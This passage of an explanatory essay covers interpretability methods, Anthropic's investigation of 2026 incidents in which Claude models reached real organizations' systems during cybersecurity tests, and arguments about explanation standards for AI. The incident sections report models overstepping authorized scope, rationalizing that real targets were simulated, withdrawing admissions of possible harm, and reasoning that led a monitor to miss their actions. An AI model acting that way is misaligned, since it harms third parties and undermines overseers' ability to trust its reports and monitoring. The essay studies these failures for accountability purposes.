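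The substitute also copies Claude's attention patterns without explaining them. These patterns determine how much the model draws on each earlier word at each point. A graph of the accountant's rejection might therefore show that information from her college year affected the verdict, but not why the model drew on it.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are successes, which prove that certain mechanisms exist but not how common they are. They warn that the method could easily miss a computation that matters for safety, so finding nothing suspicious would be only modestly reassuring. If a graph of the accountant's case had no path from her age to the verdict, that would be weak evidence that her age didn't matter.

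Even a good graph rarely shows a single reason. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model trained, like the one in Anthropic's NLA test, to exploit graders' biases, such as a supposed liking for chocolate in recipes. Asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". The paths to this answer from ordinary cooking features were stronger than the path from the features for graders' biases, apparently because training had also made the model habitually mention chocolate. Yet suppressing the bias features changed the answer to "vegetables". The explanation "to please the grader" would therefore be true but would omit the larger influence.

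A negative result is also hard to interpret when several influences act at once. DeepMind's team lists "self-repair" among the obstacles to clean experiments, because other parts of a network may compensate when researchers disable one. If ablating the age direction left the accountant's rejection rate unchanged, age might still have contributed to the original decision. The auditor had the same problem when editing her résumé, because the accountant also lacked a certificate.

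### Several mechanisms that fit

Researchers often look for a *circuit*, a small set of a model's components and connections that accounts for how it does a task. To score one, they patch or ablate everything outside the circuit and see how much of the model's behavior is left. Mueller and colleagues use this formula:

f = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(whole model) − m(nothing))

Here m is the difference between the model's scores for two answers, and "nothing" means that no component is left intact. Suppose the score for "reject" minus the score for "interview" is 3 for the whole model, 2.2 for the circuit alone, and −1 with nothing intact. The circuit then recovers 3.2 of the 4 points between −1 and 3, or 80%.

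A high score doesn't mean that researchers have found the right circuit. Maxime Méloux and colleagues argued in 2025 that several different mechanisms can fit the same evidence. *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, an essay about a very small network, gives an example. It compares two inputs, one of which produces the behavior of interest, and asks four questions about each candidate circuit:

- If the circuit's activations come from the first input and everything else comes from the second, does the behavior return?
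- If only the circuit's activations come from the second input, does the behavior disappear?
- If everything except the circuit comes from the first input, is the behavior still missing?
- If everything except the circuit comes from the second input, does the behavior survive?

Several circuits got perfect scores on the first two questions, which patching experiments are most naturally used to answer. The last two, which test the rest of the network, narrowed the candidates to one set of components, but different ways of connecting those components still scored the same. If this can happen in a toy network, researchers should be wary of calling any circuit in a large model *the* mechanism.

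Joshi and colleagues recommend claiming only as much as the evidence supports. They use Pearl's ladder of causation to sort claims, and take a model's refusal of harmful requests as their example. If a probe on one layer predicts refusals, researchers can say that the layer contains information about refusal, but not that it produces the refusal. If changing the activations changes the refusal rate, they can say that the change has this effect on the prompts they tested, but not that they have found the refusal mechanism or that the change will work against new jailbreaks. A claim about what would have happened on one particular prompt needs still stronger evidence, and it doesn't extend to other prompts.

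Joshi and colleagues consider such claims about single cases largely unverifiable without carefully controlled data. That seems too pessimistic about the rerun itself, because exact replay lets researchers repeat the accountant's rejection with one activation changed. However, researchers can't easily verify that the changed activation stood for her age and nothing else. Joshi and colleagues compare this with two iron filings, one magnetized, which look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet. Similarly, two concepts that always change together in the researchers' examples will look like one until someone finds examples that separate them.

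### The retreat from full reverse engineering

A complete account of how a model computes its answers would settle many of these questions. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had been working toward one but changed course in 2025. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk published that December, Nanda (2025) explained that the team would now focus on problems where it could check its progress on current models.

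The team was disappointed with the results of the ambitious approach, including its own. It had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and had improved their reconstruction scores, but couldn't tell how much a better score mattered. A similar problem later arose with NLAs. The reconstruction errors showed no sign of going away. On practical tasks, such as building detectors that would still work on unfamiliar text, sparse autoencoders mostly didn't have the advantages the team had predicted. Mueller and colleagues likewise found that features from sparse autoencoders were no better than ordinary neurons for locating a given concept in a model. A method in which researchers specify the concept in advance did best.

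AI models now write long chains of thought, sample thousands of words and use tools, so an explanation of how the network produces one word covers much less of a decision than it used to.

Google DeepMind argues that researchers can do a lot without full reverse engineering, though it doesn't consider the approach useless or rule out that it will eventually work. Anthropic's team didn't need to understand most of Sonnet 4.5 to find that its test results were misleading, and Karvonen and Marks reduced bias without tracing how it arose. One task DeepMind recommends is predicting which prompt changes will stop an unwanted behavior. CHIVE later tested three interpretability tools on a closely related task, and none helped.

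### More readable neurons

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that the outlook for a full account was much better than most people thought. Researchers had widely believed that a typical neuron responds to unrelated concepts. One famous neuron in an image model responded to foxes' faces and the fronts of cars. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata reinterpreted it as a detector of pointy objects, because it also responds to cats' faces and pool tables but not to a snail or a Doberman.

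In 2023, while at OpenAI, Cammarata managed to interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL. With modern AI tools, he now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. For Qwen3-32B, a larger and newer model, the figure is about 90%, counting a neuron's positive and negative activity separately. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, another 7% or so handle two related tasks and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In *I Can See Everything*, the blogger thezvi considers the work important but warns that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable.

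Earlier in 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that circuits made of neurons can be as compact as circuits made of sparse autoencoder features. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model matched its verbs to their subjects. They also found small sets of neurons that handled the step from a city to its state in the problem of cities, states and capitals. Steering these neurons changed the model's answer.

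This matters for auditing because neurons are part of the model itself, so researchers who can trace a decision through them don't need a substitute network and avoid the errors it would introduce. But an auditor who found a neuron for "older applicant" would still have to change its activity to learn whether it affected the accountant's rejection.

Neel Nanda, who leads DeepMind's interpretability team, called Cammarata's work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks that Cammarata's definition of a single meaning is too loose, and that some of the neurons still seem to have more than one. He also doubts that understanding some of what each neuron does can guarantee a complete understanding of the model, because neurons may do something quite different in combination. That objection matters most when an auditor wants to clear a model. One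 well-controlled intervention could show that age affected the accountant's rejection, but to show that age had no effect, the auditor would have to rule out every way it could have contributed.

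## The investigation of Claude's 2026 cybersecurity incidents

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic had to explain the decisions of several Claude models that had gained access to outside organizations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. Some of them kept writing that the systems they had reached were simulated.

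### The July account and the September one

In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on July 30, 2026, Anthropic mostly took the models' reasoning at face value. Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most worrying incident, had written early on that its plan would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then decided it was in a simulation, partly because the systems' clocks showed the year as 2026. Anthropic wrote that Claude "believed" the systems were part of the exercise, and called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model to behave as intended.

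Critics objected that a chain of thought can misstate what drives a model. They asked whether Anthropic had looked at the models' activations, or had inserted the opposite belief into the reasoning to see if the attacks stopped. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026), Anthropic said that what the models had known was an open question.

On September 9, Anthropic withdrew the inference, writing in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said it believed. It now blamed the models' biased reasoning, which favored whatever justified continuing, and their recklessness in pursuing the task. The assessment also disclosed a fourth incident, which Anthropic has studied less closely. Most of the experiments concern Mythos 5, whose run lasted nearly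 1,900 actions.

### What copies of the model saw

Anthropic first read the reasoning that Mythos 5 wrote between actions. In 72% of cases, the model described the result of its latest action as part of the simulation. In 27%, it didn't address whether the system was real or simulated, and in about 1%, it clearly identified the result as a sign of the real internet. The researchers then showed each result on its own to separate copies of Mythos 5 and asked whether it pointed to a real or a simulated system. The copies judged that 79% of the results pointed to a real system.

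Part of this gap may be reasonable. The original model had been told that it had no internet access, so it had reason to treat a realistic result as simulated. The copies saw only the single result.

But a starting assumption should weaken as evidence accumulates. Suppose the instructions made a simulation 1,000 times as likely as the real internet, and each result was twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. After ten independent results, the two possibilities would be about equally likely, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Mythos 5's results weren't fully independent, because anyone who built one convincing fake website would probably build others, so it would take more than ten, but the model saw hundreds. The copies were also answering a direct question, while the original model was busy with its task. Still, these differences seem unlikely to explain a gap of 79% to 1%.

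### Asking the model during the run

Anthropic also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it committed to the harmful plan, around action 70, up to 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. By action 250, the share had fallen to about 15%. This is better evidence of bias than the copies' verdicts, because the model had the same instructions throughout and the growing evidence that the system was real should have raised the share.

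During the run, the software twice replaced older text with a summary. Acknowledgments fell almost to zero after the first summary and jumped to about 40% after the second, so what the model said about its situation may have depended partly on how the latest summary described it.

Its answers also varied in ways that had nothing to do with the evidence:

- Wording: a general question such as "What's going on?" often got a different response from a pointed one about the real internet.
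- Timing: the model acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers right after a dangerous action and 17% after other actions.
- Audience: it acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when the researchers described the question as a private note that the operators would not read, compared with 13% otherwise.

Anthropic considers the last two effects small, and the timing difference could easily be chance. The audience effect suggests that the model held back concerns when it expected people to read them. But calling a question private might instead prompt the model to come up with doubts.

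When the model did concede some chance of real harm, the researchers asked why it was carrying on. It withdrew the concession in 56% of cases, and stopped or scaled back its actions in only 7%. In one exchange it put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then dismissed that as a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1% or 2%. Anthropic argues that when answers contradict each other like this, at least one can't be an honest report of what the model believed. People honestly revise their estimates when they think again, so contradiction alone doesn't prove dishonesty. But this revision is suspect because the question gave the model no new evidence and the lower estimate removed its reason to stop.

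### Changing the evidence and rerunning

Answers to follow-up questions are still self-reports. To learn what affected the model's actions, Anthropic went back to two points early in the run, edited the latest results to look more real or more fake, and had the model continue for five turns. At the later point, when the model was about to commit to its plan, the outcomes were roughly these:

| Evidence added | Wrote that the target might be real | Acted outside the test environment |
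|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 45% |
| Signs of a real system | 88% | 45% |
| Signs of a simulation | Almost never | 45% |

Signs of a real system made the model eight times as likely to write that the target might be real, but did not noticeably change what it did. At the earlier point, too, it acted outside the test environment about as often with those signs as without them. In one rerun, it wrote that it was looking at either the real thing or "a very complete simulation", and that it was "proceeding regardless".

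In a blunter edit, the researchers added a line stating that the system was live on the public internet and not an imitation. With that line added, the model never went ahead with its original plan, although in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

The model may have continued as long as a simulation seemed possible, which would explain both results. Evidence that raised doubts left the possibility open, so the model continued, and it stopped only when a statement ruled the possibility out. On this reading, "it's a simulation" was a partly faithful explanation because it helped cause the model's actions. But the model seems to have used it as an excuse rather than as a conclusion it would revise when the evidence changed.

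These reruns have weaknesses. Each one began partway through a transcript that already contained the model's earlier choices, so some of the bad behavior may just be the model continuing what it had started. When a rerun lasted several turns, another Claude model made up the results of each action. In those cases, a model that called its surroundings simulated was correct, which makes its willingness to continue harder to interpret.

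### A reminder that wears off

Anthropic suspected that Mythos 5 continued largely because it had already started. To test this, the researchers returned to points near its harmful actions and added a user message saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope. When this reminder was the last thing the model read, it stopped in 90% of replays. It stopped in 55% with one turn between the reminder and the action, 45% with two, and 40% with three. Without a reminder, it never stopped. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and found the same pattern in the two other incidents it studied closely.

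The reminder didn't include anything about whether the internet was real. So whatever the model believed about that, its behavior also depended on how recently someone had told it where the limits were, which a reader wouldn't expect from its stated reason. Position influenced the shoppers who chose stockings in a similar way.

The decline from 90% to 40% may overstate how quickly an instruction loses its effect. If the turns after the reminder came from the original run, which had no reminder, the transcript would have shown the model ignoring the user and nobody objecting. Macar and colleagues found that models often continue as if inserted text were not there, and this could be a similar effect.

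### Signs in the activations

Critics had asked for evidence from inside the models. Anthropic looked for it with NLAs, which describe activations in words, and the template lens, a simpler tool that measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word.

The template lens showed activations linked to words such as "probably" and "perhaps" slightly more often in sentences where Mythos 5 called its environment simulated (11.6% of positions) than in similar sentences (8.2%). The model wrote no such hedges in its text. In 44 of the 234 actions (19%) where the model called its environment simulated, the NLA's descriptions indicated that something was real. At one point the model wrote that it was on a simulated payment page, while the NLA described a real one.

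Anthropic justifiably calls these results inconclusive on their own and only weakly suggestive. The NLA might have identified a payment page as real even if Mythos 5 had not. "Real" can also mean that a page loaded properly, which could happen in a simulation. Because the tools often invent details, the 19% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often the same signal appears when a model is in a simulation.

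The NLA also described some of the model's answers to follow-up questions as rationalizations. It did so consistently across repeated readings for 103 (4%) of the 2,430 answers that called the model's actions harmless. One description was "building a justification for continuing". But Anthropic points out that the model was writing an argument that it could continue, so the NLA may only have been describing the text.

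### Two models with different explanations

According to the July account, the newest of the three models, an unreleased research model, had recognized a real company, declared it out of scope and stopped. Anthropic took this as a tentative sign that more advanced models behaved better.

For the September assessment, Anthropic reran that model from the turn where it had stopped, for up to ten actions each time. It backed off in 5.5% of the reruns. If each stretch of ten actions were an independent chance to stop, the model would have a 43% chance of stopping within 100 actions (1 − 0.945¹⁰). If a model that continues once tends to keep continuing, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth. Nobody could have learned from the original transcript that the model usually continued from that point.

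The model's beliefs did seem to matter in this case. It always backed off when the researchers began its reasoning with a statement that the situation was real, and never did when they began it with a statement that the internet was simulated. A neutral opening raised the rate from 5.5% to 14%, so inserting text may have had some effect of its own, but that effect is much too small to explain the difference between always and never. This model had also spent about 50,000 tokens investigating whether the internet was real before getting the answer wrong. When the researchers later suggested to the model that it had weighed the evidence unevenly, it at least partly agreed every time.

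Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, gave a different explanation. It wrote that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise because its name matched the fictional target's. The researchers tested both parts of this explanation. When they added a record showing that the company had existed for years, the model still interacted with the company's systems in 67% of reruns, compared with 69% before. Adding a notice that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23%, and most of the remaining interactions involved only reading pages. A firmer message from the operator cut the rate to zero.

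Opus 4.7's explanation seems to have been largely faithful, since the model's actions depended on permission and not on whether the company was real. But it was a very bad reason for those actions. When the researchers asked who had authorized it to access a real company's systems, the model conceded every time that nobody had.

### Why Anthropic still trusts what the model says

Anthropic says it trusts written reasoning and answers to follow-up questions most, and is less sure about resampling and interpretability. This is surprising, because the July mistake had come from trusting written reasoning. Anthropic also acknowledges that both of its preferred methods depend on the model knowing why it acted and saying so honestly, while resampling and interpretability don't.

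Its reason is that researchers have the most experience interpreting words. Results from resampling and interpretability tools can change with small details of the experimental setup, and they leave more room for interpretation. This is a sensible point about how well researchers understand each method, but it doesn't make the model's statements more reliable. Anthropic's own conclusions about Mythos 5 rest mainly on comparisons, such as asking the model the same question publicly and privately, or giving it the same decision with and without a reminder. Elsewhere in the assessment, Anthropic says it has the most confidence in such comparisons, because language models graded most of the outputs and a grader's consistent mistakes matter less when comparing two conditions.

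Anthropic's test of its monitoring found that reading a model's reasoning can help or hurt detection. The company ran the three transcripts through an automated monitor that looks for sabotage and recklessness after the fact. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's references to a simulation led the monitor to conclude that nobody could get hurt. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, it flagged about 50%. By contrast, the monitor caught the unreleased research model's incident only because the model's reasoning described the harm it was causing.

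### Whether the belief was sincere

None of these experiments settled whether Mythos 5 sincerely believed that it was in a simulation. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being dishonest. The model also never tried to hide what it had done, which is some evidence against the idea that it knew it was doing wrong. But Anthropic says that the model's shifting answers give some reason to doubt that its statements were entirely genuine. The model also never systematically tested whether its surroundings were real, and in five places it responded to signs of a real system by noting that its next step would work either way. None of those five steps was itself harmful, so they may show only that the question didn't matter for the task.

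The evidence fits a model that was sincere but reasoned badly, as people do when they talk themselves into something. It also fits a model that had no settled view and wrote whatever best suited the text in front of it, which would explain why its answers changed with the wording, the audience and the latest summary. Anthropic reports that its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief. The experiments could show what changed the model's statements and what changed its actions, but calling any of those statements the model's belief also requires a criterion for what counts as one.

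### Outside investigators

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also had an incident with Mythos 5 in July, during tests in which AISI had deliberately allowed internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unauthorized actions affecting real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) studied the worst of these runs, in which the model targeted a real software developer.

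The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to the summary the model was working from, indicating that the developer was real and had nothing to do with the test. After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that continuing would harm a real person and was out of scope. Even with all 16, it continued in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Five of the six other models they tested also often attacked in situations where the models said an attack would cause harm. When the researchers used a simpler question, asking only whether the developer was real, the gap between the models' answers and their actions was clear in just three models, including Mythos 5.

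Järviniemi and colleagues also listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that the models gave about the developer. For example, Mythos 5 inferred that the developer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI assistant, although human programmers use such files too. All 15 supported the conclusion that the developer was simulated. Ordinary carelessness should produce some mistakes in the other direction, so this is good evidence of bias. The evidence comes from AISI, a government body with no obvious reason to protect Anthropic's models. However, AISI and Anthropic shared findings as they worked, and AISI's reruns were also simulations.

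Anthropic's reruns of the same incident suggest that the model is much easier to deter before an attack than during one. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that a warning about harm to real people, added to the model's notes before the attack, reduced the chance that the model would launch it from 83% to 13%. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in 2% of reruns, and in 5% when the researchers inserted explicit evidence that the developers were real.

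METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, is investigating the four original incidents. Under its agreement with Anthropic, it can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it. The first phase was to last eight weeks and could be extended. METR does not appear to have published any findings about the incidents by early December 2026.

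Two other METR publications cover different subjects. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR's November report on how Anthropic uses AI in its own research is also separate from the incident investigation.

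METR's findings will matter because Anthropic investigated its own product. Anthropic chose the points to rerun, wrote the edits, and could not check all the automated grading by hand. It has published the Mythos 5 transcript, so anyone can dispute its reading of the model's reasoning, but repeating the reruns requires access to the model.

### If a person had done it

Suppose a company hires a security tester, tells him the practice network is sealed, and later discovers he spent a day inside other organizations' systems. He says he thought it was part of the exercise.

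Investigators could read a human tester's logs and messages, interview his colleagues and question him about every warning sign he passed. They could also show the same signs to other testers. If most of them recognized that the system was real, that finding would be comparable to the 79% result but weaker, because the other testers might be better at the job. That explanation doesn't apply to Mythos 5, since the copies that recognized the signs had exactly the same weights.

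Investigators could ask the human tester what he had believed at each stage, but by the second question he would know he was in trouble and would have to keep his answers consistent. The researchers could put each question to a copy of the model with no memory of the earlier questions, then ask it again, phrased as a private note. They could also move a reminder of the rules three steps earlier to see whether its effect faded, which investigators could not do with the tester.

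Anthropic could also redo part of Mythos 5's training, which investigators can't do with a person's upbringing. It took a version from midway through training and continued from there with more tasks designed to teach it to respect limits. In simulated tests, this version averaged 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the worst, compared with 4.1 for the final Mythos 5. Anthropic still could not identify a single root cause of the bias.

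Investigators questioning the tester would have some advantages. As with the recruiter, they could check his account against his other conduct and what he told people at the time, and look for a motive, such as a bonus for finishing. Even if they couldn't find out whether he was sincere, they could conclude that he was negligent, because negligence depends on what a careful tester would have noticed. Anthropic likewise called Mythos 5's assessment of its situation negligent as well as biased. Even in July, when it still accepted that the model believed in the simulation, Anthropic wrote that a human participant would probably have realized from the lengths Mythos 5 had to go to that this was no longer just a test.

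## Whether AI should face a higher standard than people

Anthropic could replay Mythos 5's decisions, but no investigator could replay a human security tester's. That doesn't settle whether a company owes the accountant a better-tested explanation if it uses a model to reject her than if it uses a recruiter. Philosophers began arguing about higher standards for AI before today's language models existed, at first mostly about whether machines are harder to understand than people.

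### The charge of a double standard

In 2018 a committee of the UK's House of Lords wrote that nobody should deploy an AI system with a substantial impact on people's lives unless it could fully explain its decisions, even if this meant delaying some systems. Zerilli, Knott, Maclaurin and Gavaghan (2019) object in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that people don't meet this standard either. Psychologists have found that people often misreport their reasons. Even a judge who lists the factors behind a sentence can't say how she arrived at the weight she gave each one.

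Zerilli and colleagues argue that we accept ordinary reasons from people and should accept them from algorithms too. Suppose Mary stays home on Saturday because she had an expensive week and is saving for a house. This explains her decision by what she believes and wants, without describing her neurons. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this approach the *intentional stance*. A comparable explanation from a car insurer's program might be that a driver would have qualified for the cheapest rate if no more than 10% of her driving had been at night. Zerilli and colleagues would raise the standard when the stakes are higher, whether a person or an algorithm is deciding.

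Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, puts the argument in three steps:

1. Opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as people.
2. If they are, it is a mistake to worry that they should be more transparent.
3. Therefore, it is a mistake to worry about this.

Public attitudes seem inconsistent. In three experiments, Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues found that people demanded more transparency from algorithms than from human decision-makers. Emma Young (2022) reports for the British Psychological Society that the researchers think this is because people wrongly believe they understand how others decide.

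But the insurance example counts against an equal standard. The insurer can check the claim about night driving by rerunning the program with a different figure, while a clerk who made the same claim about his own decision would be guessing.

### Two arguments for a higher standard

In 2022 the philosophers Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh gave two arguments for a higher standard. The *argument from determination* goes roughly like this:

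1. People should make consequential decisions as transparent as they feasibly can, if the cost is reasonable.
2. An algorithm's design determines its decisions, so sometimes only facts about the design explain why a decision went wrong.
3. Engineers can often supply such facts about an algorithm, but nobody can yet do this reliably for a human brain.
4. People also choose an algorithm's design and can change it, so they are more responsible for its decisions than for another person's.
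5. Therefore, algorithms should face a higher standard by default, though other considerations can override it.

Their example is the crash of a Lion Air Boeing 737 Max that killed 189 people. A faulty sensor misreported the plane's angle, and the stability software pushed the nose down. The engineers most needed to know that the design relied heavily on a single sensor. Saying that the software "believed" the plane was climbing and "decided" to correct this would leave that out.

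The *argument from proper black boxes* concerns systems that ordinary reasons can't explain at all. According to Dennett, explaining something by its beliefs and wants works only if this helps predict its behavior. Günther and Kasirzadeh imagine a network that detects dogs in pictures, using a quantity such as

x₁⁷ × (1 / x₂³) × x₄ × ∛x₅

where each x is the color of a pixel. This doesn't correspond to any belief about dogs. Another program could offer an approximate explanation in words, but nobody could verify that it captured the network's real reasons. Only an explanation of the design would be left, which is more than anyone asks of people.

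They therefore defend a higher standard for AI both when a consequential decision can't be explained without facts about the system's design and when the system is a black box with no genuine explanation in terms of beliefs and reasons.

The first argument is better. The second shows that some systems need a different kind of explanation, but not a higher standard of explanation. A printout of the formula would describe the design but be useless to almost everyone. The second argument also applies only partly to language models, since Mayne and colleagues found that models' stated reasons help somewhat in predicting their decisions.

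The fourth premise of the first argument needs some care when applied to language models, because developers choose the training method and data but not each weight. Still, a developer can redo part of a model's training, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5, so it has far more control over the model than an employer has over a recruiter's mind.

### Unfamiliar mistakes

Hill rejects the second step of the double-standard argument. Two decision-makers can be equally opaque but work very differently inside. Human thought processes evolved slowly and are much the same from person to person. AI systems change quickly, and developers build them from different data for different purposes, so they might make decisions that no person would. The extreme example is an AI that turns the universe into paper clips, but Hill also worries about new forms of racism and new ways of hiding it.

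On this view there is no double standard, because a new kind of human who was as varied and unpredictable as AI systems would face the same demand. The demand depends on how stable, uniform and safe the hidden processes are.

Calling people "safe" is generous, since their hidden prejudices have done enormous harm, but these prejudices are at least familiar. The racial bias Karvonen and Marks found in models ran in the opposite direction to the bias Bertrand and Mullainathan found in employers. An auditor who assumed that models share recruiters' prejudices would have looked for the wrong bias. Hill accepts that the case for a higher standard would weaken if people had long experience with one stable kind of AI, but developers currently release new models too often for that.

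### Reasons as commitments

The philosopher Uwe Peters challenged the first step in 2022. He accepts that people often make up reasons, but argues that giving a reason commits them to acting on it. Suppose the recruiter says he rejected the accountant because she was overqualified. If he hires someone with 30 years of experience for a similar job next week, his colleagues may call him inconsistent. To avoid this, he may start applying the reason he gave, so that it actually influences his later decisions even if he made it up.

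Peters cites follow-ups to the choice blindness experiments. People who had defended a face they didn't choose tended to pick that face when they chose again. In a study of political opinions, people who accepted a reversed version of their own view still leaned toward it a week later, especially if they had given reasons for it. An experiment that ends when someone gives a false explanation would not detect these effects.

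Peters contrasts this with a program that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend and a second program that explains the predictions. If the first relies on ethnicity and the second cites age, the explanation stays false until a programmer fixes it. A person who falsely cited age might then begin to rely on it.

Peters claims only that people are sometimes more transparent than AI, mainly where others often question their decisions, which is plausible. Because people are seldom accused of inconsistency, Peters also infers that they usually act on their stated reasons. This argument is weaker because colleagues, for example, see few of a recruiter's decisions and rarely compare them.

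The commitment also comes too late to change why the recruiter rejected the accountant, and it may make the original cause harder to find. Once he applies his stated reason consistently, his later decisions may reveal little about that rejection.

A language model differs from the systems Peters had in mind because it both makes and explains decisions, and its explanation becomes part of the text it reads next. Suppose it screens 50 applicants in one conversation and, after rejecting the accountant, writes that anyone with over ten times the required experience is overqualified. That sentence could easily affect how it treats the remaining applicants. When Hao and colleagues inserted reasons and decisions into models' chains of thought, the models' answers changed greatly. But the effect of the model's explanation may fade, as the effect of the reminders to Mythos 5 did.

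If the company screens each applicant in a separate conversation, the first copy's explanation has no influence on the other copies, because it isn't in their conversations and doesn't change their weights. The stated rule would apply more widely only if the company made it a policy, either by adding it to every copy's instructions or by saving it in notes that later conversations load. An auditor could measure the difference by screening the same 50 applicants in one conversation and in separate ones.

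### What the accountant is owed

Another argument for a higher standard is that decision-makers owe due consideration to the people they judge. Someone with power over the accountant's livelihood may wrong her by failing to give her case that consideration, even if the decision is correct. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) discusses a related idea, individual justice, which holds that people deserve to be assessed as individuals, not by rules based on similar cases. A person who reviews an algorithm's decisions may help achieve this by considering circumstances that the algorithm leaves out.

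A recruiter can give the accountant due consideration by reading her application carefully and thinking about it. It is less clear what would count as consideration by a model, so one might conclude that a company that uses a model owes her more evidence that it took her case seriously.

However, recruiters often fall short too. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) cites an eye-tracking study in which hiring managers spent an average of six seconds on each résumé. The paper also argues that any prediction about an applicant has to draw on what happened with similar people. The duty of consideration gives both companies a reason to care about more than accuracy, but it seems to apply to them equally, so it doesn't justify a higher standard for AI.

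Some philosophers instead defend a right to explanation because people need to understand decisions to speak up for themselves. Cordasco and Véliz doubt that this interest can support a general right, since explanations that serve it must be reliable and open to independent checks. Requiring such explanations can make decisions less accurate when decision-makers have to discover the right criteria as they go. For example, an experienced recruiter might spot promising applicants without being able to say how, and would choose worse if he could use only reasons that others could check. Cordasco and Véliz find a similar trade-off in AI, but they think legality, fairness and trust can still justify requiring explanations in some cases.

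In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg object to demanding more justification for certain automated decisions than for decisions in similar areas of policy. They accept that an explanation is occasionally the only way to catch an unjustified decision, but consider such cases too rare to support a right to one. Biased decisions may be common, but Karvonen and Marks found that explanations often don't expose them.

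### The argument from testability

Kleinberg and colleagues argue that algorithms can make discrimination easier to prove. They agree that nobody can tell what an algorithm will do just by reading its code, but investigators can run it to find out whether it would have accepted an applicant if one of her characteristics had been different. A hiring manager can't reliably answer that question about himself, and company records may not help. If a firm has hired 10 people for a job in five years and 20 qualifications might be relevant, there are too few cases to compare.

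In one of their examples, which resembles the accountant's case, a firm prefers security guards with less than 30 years of experience because it has found that those with more do worse. This puts older applicants at a disadvantage, and the law may require the firm to justify the preference. A rejected applicant may struggle to prove that the preference exists if managers apply it informally, but if an algorithm applies it, she can measure how much it disadvantages older people and how much job performance the firm would lose by relaxing it.

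Kleinberg and colleagues distinguish the *screener*, which scores applicants, from the *trainer*, which builds the screener using data about past workers. Investigators can ask what data the trainer used and what it was trying to predict. If a firm chose to predict punctuality and says it values punctuality most, investigators can compare that claim with years of its performance reviews.

Only part of this carries over to language models. Once the weights are fixed, an auditor can query the model much like any other screener. But its developer trained it on vast amounts of text, not specifically to predict which accountants will do well, so there may be no equivalent choice to examine. Outsiders also rarely see the training data. Kleinberg and colleagues limit their argument to systems whose components are fixed and stored. They warn that without rules requiring companies to keep records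 and provide access, algorithms could make discrimination even harder to detect.

Testability can justify holding AI to a higher standard even if machines are no more opaque than people. Zerilli and colleagues thought a higher standard would probably be justified if AI became much more accurate and less discriminatory than people. But they wrote that, as far as they knew, nobody had argued that algorithms have a greater potential for transparency. Kleinberg and colleagues were arguing almost exactly that at about the same time. If Kleinberg and colleagues are right, even opaque AI may be at least as transparent as people, as the double-standard argument claims, and this would be a reason to expect more of it.

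Günther and Kasirzadeh's first argument also relies on feasibility, but it requires engineers to explain a system's design. Many of the tests described earlier only require auditors to run the system.

### From "can be tested" to "should be tested"

Being able to run a test doesn't oblige anyone to run it. An auditor could find out whether a hiring model prefers résumés in a particular font, but few applicants would be entitled to know. The argument for testing AI more than people needs another premise, perhaps that whoever controls an important decision should check it for serious unfairness when the check works, costs a reasonable amount and wrongs nobody. This premise applies to people as well as AI. It justifies testing AI more than people only if testing AI is more useful, cheaper or less objectionable.

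An accountant misses out on the same job whether a recruiter or a model rejects her. The stakes of a single decision are therefore a reason to test both, but not a reason to hold the model to a higher standard.

Scale can be a reason to hold AI to a higher standard than people. If a recruiter sees 1,000 applicants a year and unfairly rejects 3% of them, that affects 30 people. A model with the same error rate that screens a million applicants unfairly rejects 30,000, and a single audit might prevent most of those rejections. Zerilli and colleagues reply that some people, such as supreme court judges, also affect millions, and that a bigger impact simply means higher stakes. This is true, but a screening model replaces recruiters, who each affect far fewer people.

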